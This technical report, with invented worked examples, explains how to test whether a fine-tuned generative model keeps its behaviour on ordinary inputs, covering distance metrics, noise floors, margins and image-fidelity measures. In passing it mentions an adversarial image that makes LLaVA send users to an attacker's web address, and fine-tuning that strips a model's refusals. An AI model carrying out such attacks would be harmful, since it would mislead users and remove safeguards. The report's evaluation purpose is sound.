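# Checking that a fine-tuned generative model keeps its behaviour on ordinary inputs

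## What it means for a fine-tuned model to keep its behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained machine-learning model. During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Developers then fine-tune it to perform specific tasks or to specialise in a particular domain, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the term.

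Fine-tuning usually has a narrow purpose. A laboratory may want an image model to handle MRI scans, or a company may want its chatbot to stop giving one kind of answer, and both want the model's other behaviour to stay the same. Checking this is harder than it sounds, partly because "stay the same" has more than one meaning. Any such check compares the fine-tuned model with the original model, which in this report always means the model before fine-tuning.

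### Four kinds of model

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. A learned codec is an autoencoder that also writes the latent to a compact file. In the codec that Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) describe in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, the encoder computes the latent $y = f(x)$ from the image $x$, a rounding step turns $y$ into $\hat{y}$, and the decoder returns $\hat{x} = g(\hat{y})$. Training minimises $R + \lambda D$, where $R$ is the expected file size, $D$ is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to reducing that difference. The behaviour to preserve is the rebuilt image and, for a codec, the file size.

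A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over a number of steps, usually guided by a text prompt. In training, its network receives real images mixed with known amounts of noise and learns to estimate the noise. Many text-to-image systems are latent diffusion models, in which the network denoises the latents of a separately trained autoencoder rather than pixels. The model's behaviour is the image it produces for a given prompt and starting noise.

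A vision encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding. It generates nothing itself, but generative systems can depend on it. The best-known example is CLIP, whose developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two systems that answer questions about pictures. In both, a language model writes the answer using vectors from CLIP's encoder.

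A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour therefore includes both the text and the probabilities, which the text doesn't show. Two models can produce the same word even if one gave it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on new training data. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024), a study of language-model updates, writes the result as $\theta + \Delta$, where $\theta$ is the original weights and $\Delta$ is the learned change. In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight. With an adapter such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weights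 stay fixed and training produces only a compact $\Delta$ to add to them.

Both methods can affect inputs other than those the developer had in mind, since the same weights process every input. A small $\Delta$ does not guarantee a small change in behaviour either. A developer can at least make sure that the model is equivalent to the pretrained one when fine-tuning begins. *DA-VAE* (2026) does this exactly, by adding new layers to a pretrained diffusion model and setting their starting values to zero. The model must then depart from this equivalence to learn anything, so how far its behaviour has changed on other inputs has to be measured afterwards.

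One reason to keep the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged is economic: pre-training is expensive, and even a little fine-tuning can damage the result. The fine-tuning that Schlarmann and colleagues applied to CLIP took only about 0.2% of the computation of the original training. Keeping behaviour unchanged also helps users. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that people learn what a model can and cannot do and have to revise that understanding with every update, which is most annoying when the new version fails at something the old one did well. Other software may also depend on the model's exact outputs.

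### Benign and adversarial inputs

A benign input is the kind of input that ordinary users supply, not one chosen to make the model fail. Researchers also call a benign image a clean input. A grainy holiday photograph still counts as clean, because the term doesn't refer to picture quality.

An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or designed to make the model fail. Schlarmann and colleagues give the usual definition for image classifiers. Take an image $x$ whose right label is $y$. Another valid image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier's top choice for $z$ is something other than $y$, and if

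$$\|z - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The second condition keeps $z$ close to $x$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the test allows, and $p$ determines how that change is measured. Under the measure these researchers use, a budget of 4/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer will hardly notice. In one of their illustrations, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder correctly describes a photograph of a busy street, but after a change of that size it tells the user to visit a web address chosen by the attacker.

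Text has no equally natural $\varepsilon$, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request. An adversarial input to a language model is more often a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's restrictions.

### As good, the same, or as safe

After fine-tuning, a developer may report that the model is as good as before, gives the same outputs as before, or is as safe as before. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

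The claim that a fine-tuned model is as good as before is a claim about scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such scores capability metrics in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Examples are accuracy and perplexity, which measures how improbable real text is according to a language model. The comparison uses one overall score for each model.

To support the claim that two models' outputs are the same, we need what Dutta and colleagues call a distance metric, which measures how far apart the outputs are on the same inputs. They use the share of answers that flip between right and wrong, and KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They studied language models compressed to save memory, and found that many answers changed even though accuracy barely did. They conclude that distance is a better measure than accuracy for compressed models, because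 a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original.

Unlike compression, fine-tuning is meant to change some of the model's answers. The case for distance metrics therefore carries over only to the inputs that fine-tuning was supposed to leave alone. On the inputs it was supposed to change, a distance of zero would mean that it had failed.

The two kinds of metric can be far apart. Suppose the original and fine-tuned models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has one right answer. Each model then makes 20 errors, and the gap between the metrics depends on whether those errors fall on the same questions.

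| | Errors fall on the same questions | Errors are independent (expected numbers) | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Right before, wrong after | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both models wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Questions with different answers | 0 to 20 | 32 to 36 | 40 |

Accuracy is 80% in every column. When both models get a question wrong, they may give the same wrong answer or different ones, so the bottom row gives a range for columns where this happens. A user who relied on the original model would find no changed answers at one end of the table and 40 at the other.

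A small distance between the original and fine-tuned models limits how much capability the fine-tuned model can have lost on the inputs tested. If only one answer in 100 has changed, accuracy cannot have moved by more than one percentage point, because an unchanged answer is still right or still wrong. Equal capability is weaker evidence of a small distance, since two models can be equally accurate and still differ in many of their answers.

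Some studies measure both benchmark accuracy and agreement with the base model's outputs. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a language model with an extra layer that blocks malicious fine-tuning and an adapter meant to cancel the layer's effect on ordinary outputs. The researchers first measured accuracy on a question-answering benchmark. They then compared the outputs produced with the adapter to the base model's on 500 benign samples, and the most probable token matched in every case. The second test is much stronger evidence that ordinary users would notice no difference.

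Neither test gives much evidence about safety. Whether a model is as safe as before depends on how it responds to harmful requests and adversarial inputs, which a benign test set excludes by definition. A language model could stop refusing dangerous requests and keep its arithmetic score, because arithmetic questions contain nothing to refuse. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other built-in safety measures is a known form of attack, which NIST's glossary calls "fine-tuning circumvention". Only a model with identical outputs on every possible input would satisfy all three claims at once, and nobody can test every possible input.

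### When sameness is the right goal

Keeping the same behaviour matters most when the model's outputs go to a frozen downstream model, meaning a classifier or language model that nobody retrains. The downstream model learned from the original outputs, so it can perform worse on the new ones even if they are better by the fine-tuned model's own standard.

In *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior*, Bischof, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX 3 on surface-normal maps, images that record which way each visible surface faces. Its reconstruction error fell from 3.54 to 1.54 degrees, which would look like a clear success to anyone who tested the autoencoder alone. But the generator's diffusion model, which was still frozen, now received latents unlike those it had trained on, and its denoising loss rose by 40%, from 0.136 to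 0.190.

Engineers often respond by leaving the sensitive part of the model unchanged. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) explains that JPEG AI, the international standard for learned image codecs, fixes the decoders but not the encoder. A manufacturer may therefore fine-tune an encoder, as long as its latents still work with the fixed decoders.

Even here, the system may not need exact sameness. Bischof and colleagues also trained a version of the autoencoder with a penalty on latents that the frozen diffusion model denoised badly. Its latents were further from the originals than those of the version without the penalty, yet the diffusion model's loss on them fell from 0.136 to 0.036. The new latents also varied less, which may explain part of the drop, and the researchers trained each version only once. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation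 in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for vision encoders. Replacing the CLIP encoder in LLaVA with a fine-tuned one improved results without any change to the language model. The downstream model needs compatible input. Keeping that input the same is the safe way to ensure compatibility, and the easiest to check, because it requires no knowledge of what other input the downstream model can handle.

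For some components, closeness to the original even comes with a guarantee. Schlarmann and colleagues prove one for CLIP, which classifies an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embeddings of candidate captions. If $\phi_0(x)$ is the original embedding of an image and $\phi_1(x)$ the fine-tuned one, the similarity to any caption changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|}\,\|\phi_1(x) - \phi_0(x)\| .$$

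The bound holds for every caption, including ones that no test contained. A good accuracy score on a list of captions offers nothing comparable.

Fine-tuning should change the original behaviour where it was faulty. Schlarmann and colleagues wanted CLIP's output to stay the same on clean images, so that LLaVA would need no retraining, and to change on adversarial images, where the original output was wrong. Averaging the distance between the original and new outputs over both kinds of image would have been meaningless, because it would have combined wanted and unwanted changes. The developer has to decide beforehand on which inputs the output should stay the same and on which it should change.

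It is harder to say whether anything has been lost when the original model gave a wrong answer and the fine-tuned model gives a different wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues don't count such changes as flips, partly because users may care less about them. Echterhoff and colleagues think these changes should count, because a user may have learned to work around a familiar error and will not be prepared for a new one. That seems right for a tool that people use daily, but much less so where nobody has had the chance to get used to the errors.

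### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company photographs goods on a conveyor belt. An autoencoder removes the camera noise from each photograph, and a classifier assigns the cleaned image to a product category. Another firm supplied the classifier, and the company cannot retrain it. When the company installs a second type of camera with a different kind of noise, it fine-tunes the autoencoder to remove that noise too. Photographs from the old cameras should come out as they did before.

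To check this, the company has 10,000 test images from the old cameras, each with a known category. Write $A_0$ for the original autoencoder, $A_1$ for the fine-tuned one and $C$ for the classifier. For every test image $x$, the company can compare the two cleaned images, $A_0(x)$ and $A_1(x)$, and the categories the classifier assigns to them, $C(A_0(x))$ and $C(A_1(x))$. The number of images classified correctly before and after fine-tuning is a capability metric for the whole chain. The difference between the two cleaned images is a distance metric, and so is the number of images whose assigned category changes.

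According to *You've Seen Enough* (2026), a substantial part of modern images and video goes to machine-vision systems without any person looking at it. Lu and colleagues warn that neither pixel-by-pixel fidelity nor visual quality is a sufficient test for a codec used this way. In *Progressive Learned Image Compression for Machine Perception*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) adapted a codec for this kind of use. They started from a codec trained for human viewers, froze its weights, and trained small added modules so that a pretrained classifier would do well on the decoded images. They added no module to one part of the codec, because a fixed probability model encodes that part's output and would no longer fit if the output changed.

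The company's 10,000 images are all benign. They came from the belt during normal operation, and nobody picked or altered them to make the autoencoder or the classifier fail.

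## Setting up the comparison with the original model

The company's 10,000 photographs all came from the old cameras, so they can't be used to check what fine-tuning did to other kinds of image. The developer therefore begins the comparison with the original model by choosing inputs, then freezes the test set, fixes the settings and scoring code, measures how much the original model's results vary between repeated runs, and decides how large a loss would be acceptable. The developer should do all of this before anyone sees a result from the fine-tuned model, because each choice is easy to adjust afterwards in that model's favour.

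### Choosing and freezing the inputs

The test set should contain inputs like the fine-tuning data, inputs near it and inputs far from it. For the company, the first group is new-camera photographs held out of training, which test whether fine-tuning achieved its purpose. The old-camera photographs are near, since they show the same goods and belt with different noise. The far group could contain photographs of goods that the company rarely handles, or photographs taken under different lighting. Any change in the autoencoder's outputs on the near and far groups is spillover, meaning change on inputs that fine-tuning should have left alone.

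Each group needs its own result, since an average can hide a large change in one of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small language models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them on new medical questions and on questions unrelated to medicine. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but some of the separate scores did. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two kinds that had shifted most clearly. For one of them, the drop was 12 percentage points on the new questions, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run. Some shrinkage is normal when a result is chosen for its size, which is a good reason to confirm any surprising loss on fresh inputs.

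Running both models on every input can take a lot of compute. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, suggest dropping inputs whose score is unlikely to change. They ran an unmodified Llama model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The other questions still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 score changes that a compressed version of the model produced. Dropping the 5,604 questions therefore works well for compression, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, which can change answers even on questions where the original model's score was always the same.

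Once chosen, the inputs must not change. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published results for compressed models and their originals and found cases where the two had answered different questions. Nobody could have noticed this from the published averages. Singh accepted a pair of answers only if the two prompts had the same hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if even one character does.

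Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a similar safeguard into a tool that tests each new version of a text classifier before release. Alteron generates a test set once, records its hashes and stores the outputs of the last accepted version. It also alters inputs in ways that should have a known effect on the label. For example, adding a space should leave the label unchanged. The researchers tried the tool on three successive updates of a classifier: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among the 7,513 inputs that both versions classified correctly, the share that passed the extra-space test fell from 69% to 45%.

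These models were classifiers, not generative models. Alteron flags any drop beyond a threshold that the user sets, without a significance test, so the 16 flags are not proven losses. The tool compares only inputs that both versions get right. This separates sensitivity to small alterations from ordinary mistakes, but it leaves out every input that the update newly gets wrong. A developer checking whether behaviour was preserved needs to count those too.

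### Fixing the settings and the test code

Both models must receive identical inputs and run with the same settings. For a language model, these include the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the decoding rule, which determines how the model picks each token. If the models use random numbers, both runs should start from the same seed so that two image generators, for example, begin with the same noise. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, treats numerical precision, graphics processor (GPU) type and batch size as separate factors, each to be varied only while the others stay fixed. The test record should include all of these settings.

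A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at zero to remove randomness unless zero is the temperature of interest. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, so its variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. Miller recommends keeping the normal temperature and either averaging several answers per question or, where possible, scoring the probability of the right answer directly.

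A result holds only for the settings that produced it. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 2% of the medical questions when it reasoned step by step before answering, and to 42% with reasoning switched off. For any setting that users can change, the developer has to run the comparison under each value users are likely to choose.

The scoring code matters just as much. Singh rescored an unmodified model's outputs on a set of arithmetic word problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

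A smaller change in the total can still hide many changes in individual results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) found this with V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta that predicts how a scene will develop. They used 506 pairs of videos, each with one physically possible and one impossible event. The model passes a test if its prediction error is lower on the possible video. The researchers ran each test under four settings and labelled it by the number of settings in which the model passed. They then revised the test code but kept the weights, videos and tests the same.

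The first revision corrected a fault that had averaged empty padding values into the scores. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed label, and eight of those switched between passing under all four settings and failing under all four. The second revision deliberately changed how much earlier video the scoring used, which raised accuracy to 51.1% and changed 214 labels. The number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, but the percentage rose because more tests ended in a two-two tie, which the calculation excludes.

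Huo and colleagues examined these two revisions after the fact, on one system, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. They do show that a developer who updates the test code between two runs could easily blame fine-tuning for a difference the update caused. Huo and colleagues recommend treating the test code as part of the system and giving each revision its own version number. Storing the raw outputs of both models also helps, since the developer can then rescore them all whenever the code changes.

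### Scoring language models on the same preceding words

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one early difference can change the rest of its output. This can happen without any fine-tuning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which one model answered a prompt under greedy decoding, first alone and then in a batch of eight identical copies of the prompt. The two answers diverged at token 58, although larger batches reproduced the first answer.

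The cause is rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on the batch, and a different order changes the last digits of the sum. This matters when two tokens have almost the same probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers continued differently from there. A word-by-word comparison of freely written answers would count every later word as a difference.

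Teacher forcing avoids this by scoring both models on a text that neither of them is writing at the time. The developer takes a prompt $x$ and a fixed continuation $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$. At each position $t$, both models receive the prompt and the same preceding tokens, and the developer compares their probabilities for the next token:

$$p_0(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \quad\text{and}\quad p_1(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

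where $p_0$ belongs to the original model and $p_1$ to the fine-tuned one. The next position then uses $y_t$ from the fixed text, whichever token the models preferred. A disagreement at token 58 counts once, and the comparison at token 59 starts from equal terms. The original model's own answers to ordinary prompts make a good fixed text, because they are what users were getting before. Ordinary held-out text also works: *SHq* (2026) scores compressed models against their originals on the same 500,000 tokens.

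Teacher forcing cannot replace a test of whole answers, because the fine-tuned model never continues from its own mistakes and all tokens count equally. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, points out that token agreement gives a wrong space the same weight as a wrong digit. A developer needs teacher forcing to measure how far the probabilities have moved, and freely generated answers to find out whether the movement matters.

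### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference a test measures between two runs of the original model. Without it, evaluators cannot tell how much of a measured change came from fine-tuning. Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on an unmodified Llama model, and 1.3% of the scores changed between right and wrong. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU raised this figure to between 2.4% and 2.8%. A fine-tuned model that changes 2% of scores may therefore be indistinguishable from the original running on another machine.

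Each metric needs its own noise floor. In the identical rerun, the answers that became wrong almost cancelled those that became right, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Changes cancel less reliably on a small test. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems. The variation disappeared when the researchers did the arithmetic at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

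Random sampling further increases the differences that appear even when the model hasn't changed. In Kaplan's study of faster ways to run models, repeated runs of an unmodified model at temperature 0.7 agreed on only 31 of 40 difficult problems with checkable answers. Kaplan also had an AI judge use a seven-point scale to rate two sets of that model's answers to 220 prompts. The average difference should be zero even if the judge is biased, because both sets come from the same model. It was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A difference clearly away from zero would have pointed to a fault in the test.

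In the later study of fine-tuned models, Kaplan repeated this check on 40 combinations of model and settings. For one kind of behaviour, the interval excluded zero in two of them, which is what chance would produce. But readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so running the original and fine-tuned models side by side is better than comparing new outputs with a stored set from another machine. Anyone fine-tuning with an adapter can also load an adapter whose values are all zero. This makes the model mathematically identical to the original, so any difference beyond the usual noise comes from the software that applies the adapter.

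*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls a compressed model lossless for practical purposes if it stays within the original's run-to-run variation. This is sensible when the variation is small, but when it is large, as with Kaplan's 40 problems, a model could get much worse and still pass. Run-to-run variation therefore cannot also define how much loss is acceptable.

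### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that the developer is willing to accept, and it should be based on the consequences of errors. If the developer can tolerate 50 more misclassified photographs in every 10,000, the margin is 0.5 percentage points. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) bases its margin of 3 points on the differences between model sizes. The smallest gain from moving up to a larger model was 5.2 points, so a loss of under 3 points is smaller than the gain from any such move. The study's verdicts held for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points.

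A margin is of little use if the developer picks it after seeing the result. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026), which tests compressed models that control robots, sets two limits beforehand. A loss up to the lower limit counts as acceptable, and a loss beyond the higher limit counts as degradation if the evidence is strong enough. Any other result is labelled unresolved, which makes developers less tempted to report it as a pass.

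### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. The company runs both autoencoders on its 10,000 old-camera photographs and passes the cleaned images to the classifier. Correct answers fall from 9,400 to 9,380, a drop of 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of 0.5.

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9,250 | 150 | 9,400 |
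| Wrong before | 130 | 470 | 600 |
| Total | 9,380 | 620 | 10,000 |

Only the 280 changed answers affect the difference. Write $b = 150$ for the answers that went from right to wrong, $c = 130$ for those that went from wrong to right, and $n$ for the number of photographs. The change in accuracy is $(c-b)/n = -0.2$ points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares language models before and after fine-tuning, gives the standard error for this design:

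$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (c-b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{280 - 0.04}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.167 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.53 to +0.13 points.

Pairing made this interval much narrower. If the company had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of photographs, the standard error would have been 0.34 points, and the company would have needed about four times as many photographs for the same precision. Singh found almost the same ratio, 4.2, across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models.

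The company can check whether fine-tuning has reduced accuracy with McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted to language models. If fine-tuning had made no difference to accuracy, each of the 280 changed answers would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 400/280 \approx 1.43$, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of changes in each direction. This gives a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time, so the company has not found a significant loss.

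It has not shown that the loss is acceptable either. The whole interval would have to lie above −0.5, but its lower end is −0.53, so a true loss slightly larger than the margin is still compatible with the data. The first test checks for evidence of a loss, and a company could pass it by testing too few photographs to detect one. The second requires evidence that any loss is within the margin, which a small test set cannot provide.

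A loss can also be statistically significant but small enough to accept. When Kübler and colleagues ran a larger Llama model with part of its working memory at lower precision, accuracy fell by 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.14. The loss is statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends only to about −0.56, so a user with a margin of 1 point could accept it. Inconclusive results like the company's are more common. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, 1,207 neither showed a detectable difference nor established equivalence within 2 points.

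Whether the company's model passes depends on the choice of interval. Singh uses a 90% interval, which accepts a 5% risk of passing a model whose true loss equals the margin. Here that interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.08, so the model would pass. A 95% interval halves that risk. Either interval is defensible, but the company has to choose it, along with the margin, before the test.

### How many inputs the test needs

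Let $p_d$ be the share of answers that change between right and wrong in either direction, and $m$ the margin. If the true difference in accuracy is zero, the standard error is $\sqrt{p_d/n}$. To pass, the measured change has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors above $-m$. A measurement centred on zero lands above −0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, called 80% power, the margin must therefore equal $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors:

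$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, p_d}{m^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.028}{0.005^2} \approx 8{,}800 .$$

The company needs about 8,800 paired photographs when 2.8% of answers change. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. The share of changed answers usually has to be estimated from a pilot run or from similar models, and the difficulty of the task is a poor guide to it. In Singh's data, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions needed far fewer items than an easier general-knowledge one, because compression changed fewer of its answers.

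With a 90% interval, the same formula gives about 6,900 inputs. Singh also uses the formula for two-sided equivalence, which requires ruling out both a gain and a loss beyond the margin. It gives too few inputs for this, because each side passes with 80% probability, so both pass only about 60% of the time.

The company's test failed even though it used 10,000 photographs, more than the calculated requirement of 8,800. That figure assumes that fine-tuning caused no loss, and even then one test in five would fail. If the true loss is 0.2 points, it is only 0.3 points from the margin, and the requirement rises to about 24,400. The company could collect a fresh set of that size. It should not keep adding photographs and recalculating until the whole interval is above −0.5, because each recalculation gives it another chance to pass by luck.

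These numbers apply to each group of inputs separately. If the near and far groups must both pass, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing, the overall chance of passing is about 64%.

The calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent. Ten pictures of the same box provide less evidence than pictures of ten different boxes, because an autoencoder that blurs the label in one picture will probably blur it in the others. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error of a model's score was three times as large once the calculation accounted for the grouping. If the same were true of the company's comparison, it would need about nine times as many photographs. Huo and colleagues accounted for grouping by resampling whole scenes, each of which supplied two tests, and the company could resample whole boxes.

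## Measuring reconstruction fidelity and changes in generated images

In its comparison, the company counted how many cleaned photographs the classifier got right, which doesn't measure how much the photographs themselves changed. With an autoencoder or codec, a developer can compare each reconstructed image with the input or with the original model's reconstruction. A text-to-image model has no input image, so the developer has to compare its output with the original model's.

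### Comparing two images

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE). For two images $x$ and $z$ with $N$ pixel values each, it is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-z_i)^2 .$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,z)=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(x,z)},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.001 is 30 dB. Cutting the MSE to a tenth adds 10 dB, and halving it adds about 3 dB. PSNR is infinite for identical images, so it is easier to record a noise floor as an MSE.

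An MSE of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.032, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Very different changes can produce this MSE. One is brightening the whole picture by 8 steps, which few viewers would notice. Another is turning an 8 by 8 pixel patch from black to white in a 256 by 256 greyscale image, which could wipe out a digit on a label. Both give a PSNR of about 30 dB, because the average doesn't depend on where the errors are.

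The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. If $\mu_x$ and $\mu_z$ are the mean values in a window, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ the variances and $\sigma_{xz}$ the covariance, the window's score is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z+c_1)(2\sigma_{xz}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+c_2)} .$$

The terms with means compare brightness, and the terms with variances compare contrast and pattern. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on a 0 to 1 scale, prevent division by numbers close to zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

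On a flat grey area with value 0.5, brightening by 0.032 gives an SSIM of 0.998, while random noise with the same MSE gives about 0.47. PSNR is 30 dB in both cases. SSIM is therefore good at showing leftover noise on plain surfaces, but it is an average and can hide small defects. With the usual window of 11 by 11 pixels, the black-to-white patch touches only about 0.5% of the windows, so the overall score would stay near 0.99 even if those windows all scored zero. Many implementations also convert images to greyscale first and so miss changes of hue.

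LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which images look alike. *HMARK* (2025), a study of image watermarks, explains that a score of 0 means the images are perceptually identical. If a decoder redraws grass with slightly different blades, LPIPS changes little, while PSNR gets much worse. This is a weakness when the exact detail matters, as in a serial number, because plausible invented texture can score well. The network was also trained on photographs, so its scores are less trustworthy for medical scans.

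Researchers usually report several measures because each one misses something. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026), which fine-tunes the autoencoder of an image-editing model, uses PSNR and SSIM for pixels, LPIPS for appearance and the similarity of CLIP embeddings for meaning. It also passes images through the autoencoder repeatedly and measures the error over the passes. This test is sensible for a tool whose users edit and save the same picture many times, since small errors can build up.

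Averaging over a test set can hide damage too. In an invented example, the fine-tuned autoencoder's output has a PSNR of 40 dB against the original's on 9,900 of the company's photographs and 20 dB on the other 100. The mean PSNR is 39.8 dB, which looks almost perfect. Averaging the squared errors before converting to decibels gives 37.0 dB. The typical error on the 100 bad photographs is about 25 steps out of 255. The company would find these photographs only by listing the lowest PSNR values, so it should report something like the bottom 1% and look at those pictures.

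### Fidelity to the input and fidelity to the original model

We can measure the distance from the fine-tuned model's reconstruction $A_1(x)$ to the input $x$ to assess fidelity to the input, or to the original model's reconstruction $A_0(x)$ to assess fidelity to that model.

Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the root mean squared errors of the two reconstructions against the input, and $e_{01}$ the root mean squared difference between them. The triangle inequality gives

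$$|e_0-e_1|\;\leq\; e_{01}\;\leq\; e_0+e_1 .$$

Suppose both models reconstruct an image at 30 dB, so each has a root-mean-square error of 0.032 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The difference between the two reconstructions can be anywhere from zero to 0.063 (a PSNR of 24 dB). If the models' errors are unrelated, the PSNR between the reconstructions will be about 27 dB. So if PSNR against the input stays at 30 dB, the new model is as faithful to the input as the old one, but their outputs may still differ from each other by more than either differs from the input.

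A fine-tuned model can also match the original model's output closely and still reconstruct the input poorly, if the original did. For example, if the original's reconstruction has a PSNR of only 25 dB against the input, and the fine-tuned model's output has a PSNR of 40 dB against that reconstruction, the fine-tuned model's PSNR against the input will be between 23.6 and 26.7 dB.

Fidelity to the input is the wrong goal for the company, because its autoencoder is supposed to remove noise. An autoencoder that returned every photograph unchanged would have perfect fidelity. The company should compare $A_1(x)$ with $A_0(x)$ on old-camera photographs. On new-camera photographs, where the output is meant to change, it needs a clean reference. It could stop the belt, photograph the same box 100 times and average the pictures, which cuts the variance of the random noise to a hundredth.

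Better fidelity to the input may not help the rest of the system. Bischof and colleagues, who fine-tuned FLUX 3's autoencoder on surface-normal maps, also fine-tuned it on MRI scans of knees. Fine-tuning for reconstruction alone raised the PSNR of an encoded and decoded scan from 28.55 to 31.39 dB. Adding their penalty, which keeps latents easy for the diffusion model to denoise, limited the PSNR to 28.98 dB. They then fine-tuned the diffusion model on each version's latents and used it to reconstruct scans from a twelfth of the usual measurements. On this task, the version with the penalty did better, with 29.52 dB against 28.87, and was ahead on all 96 test slices.

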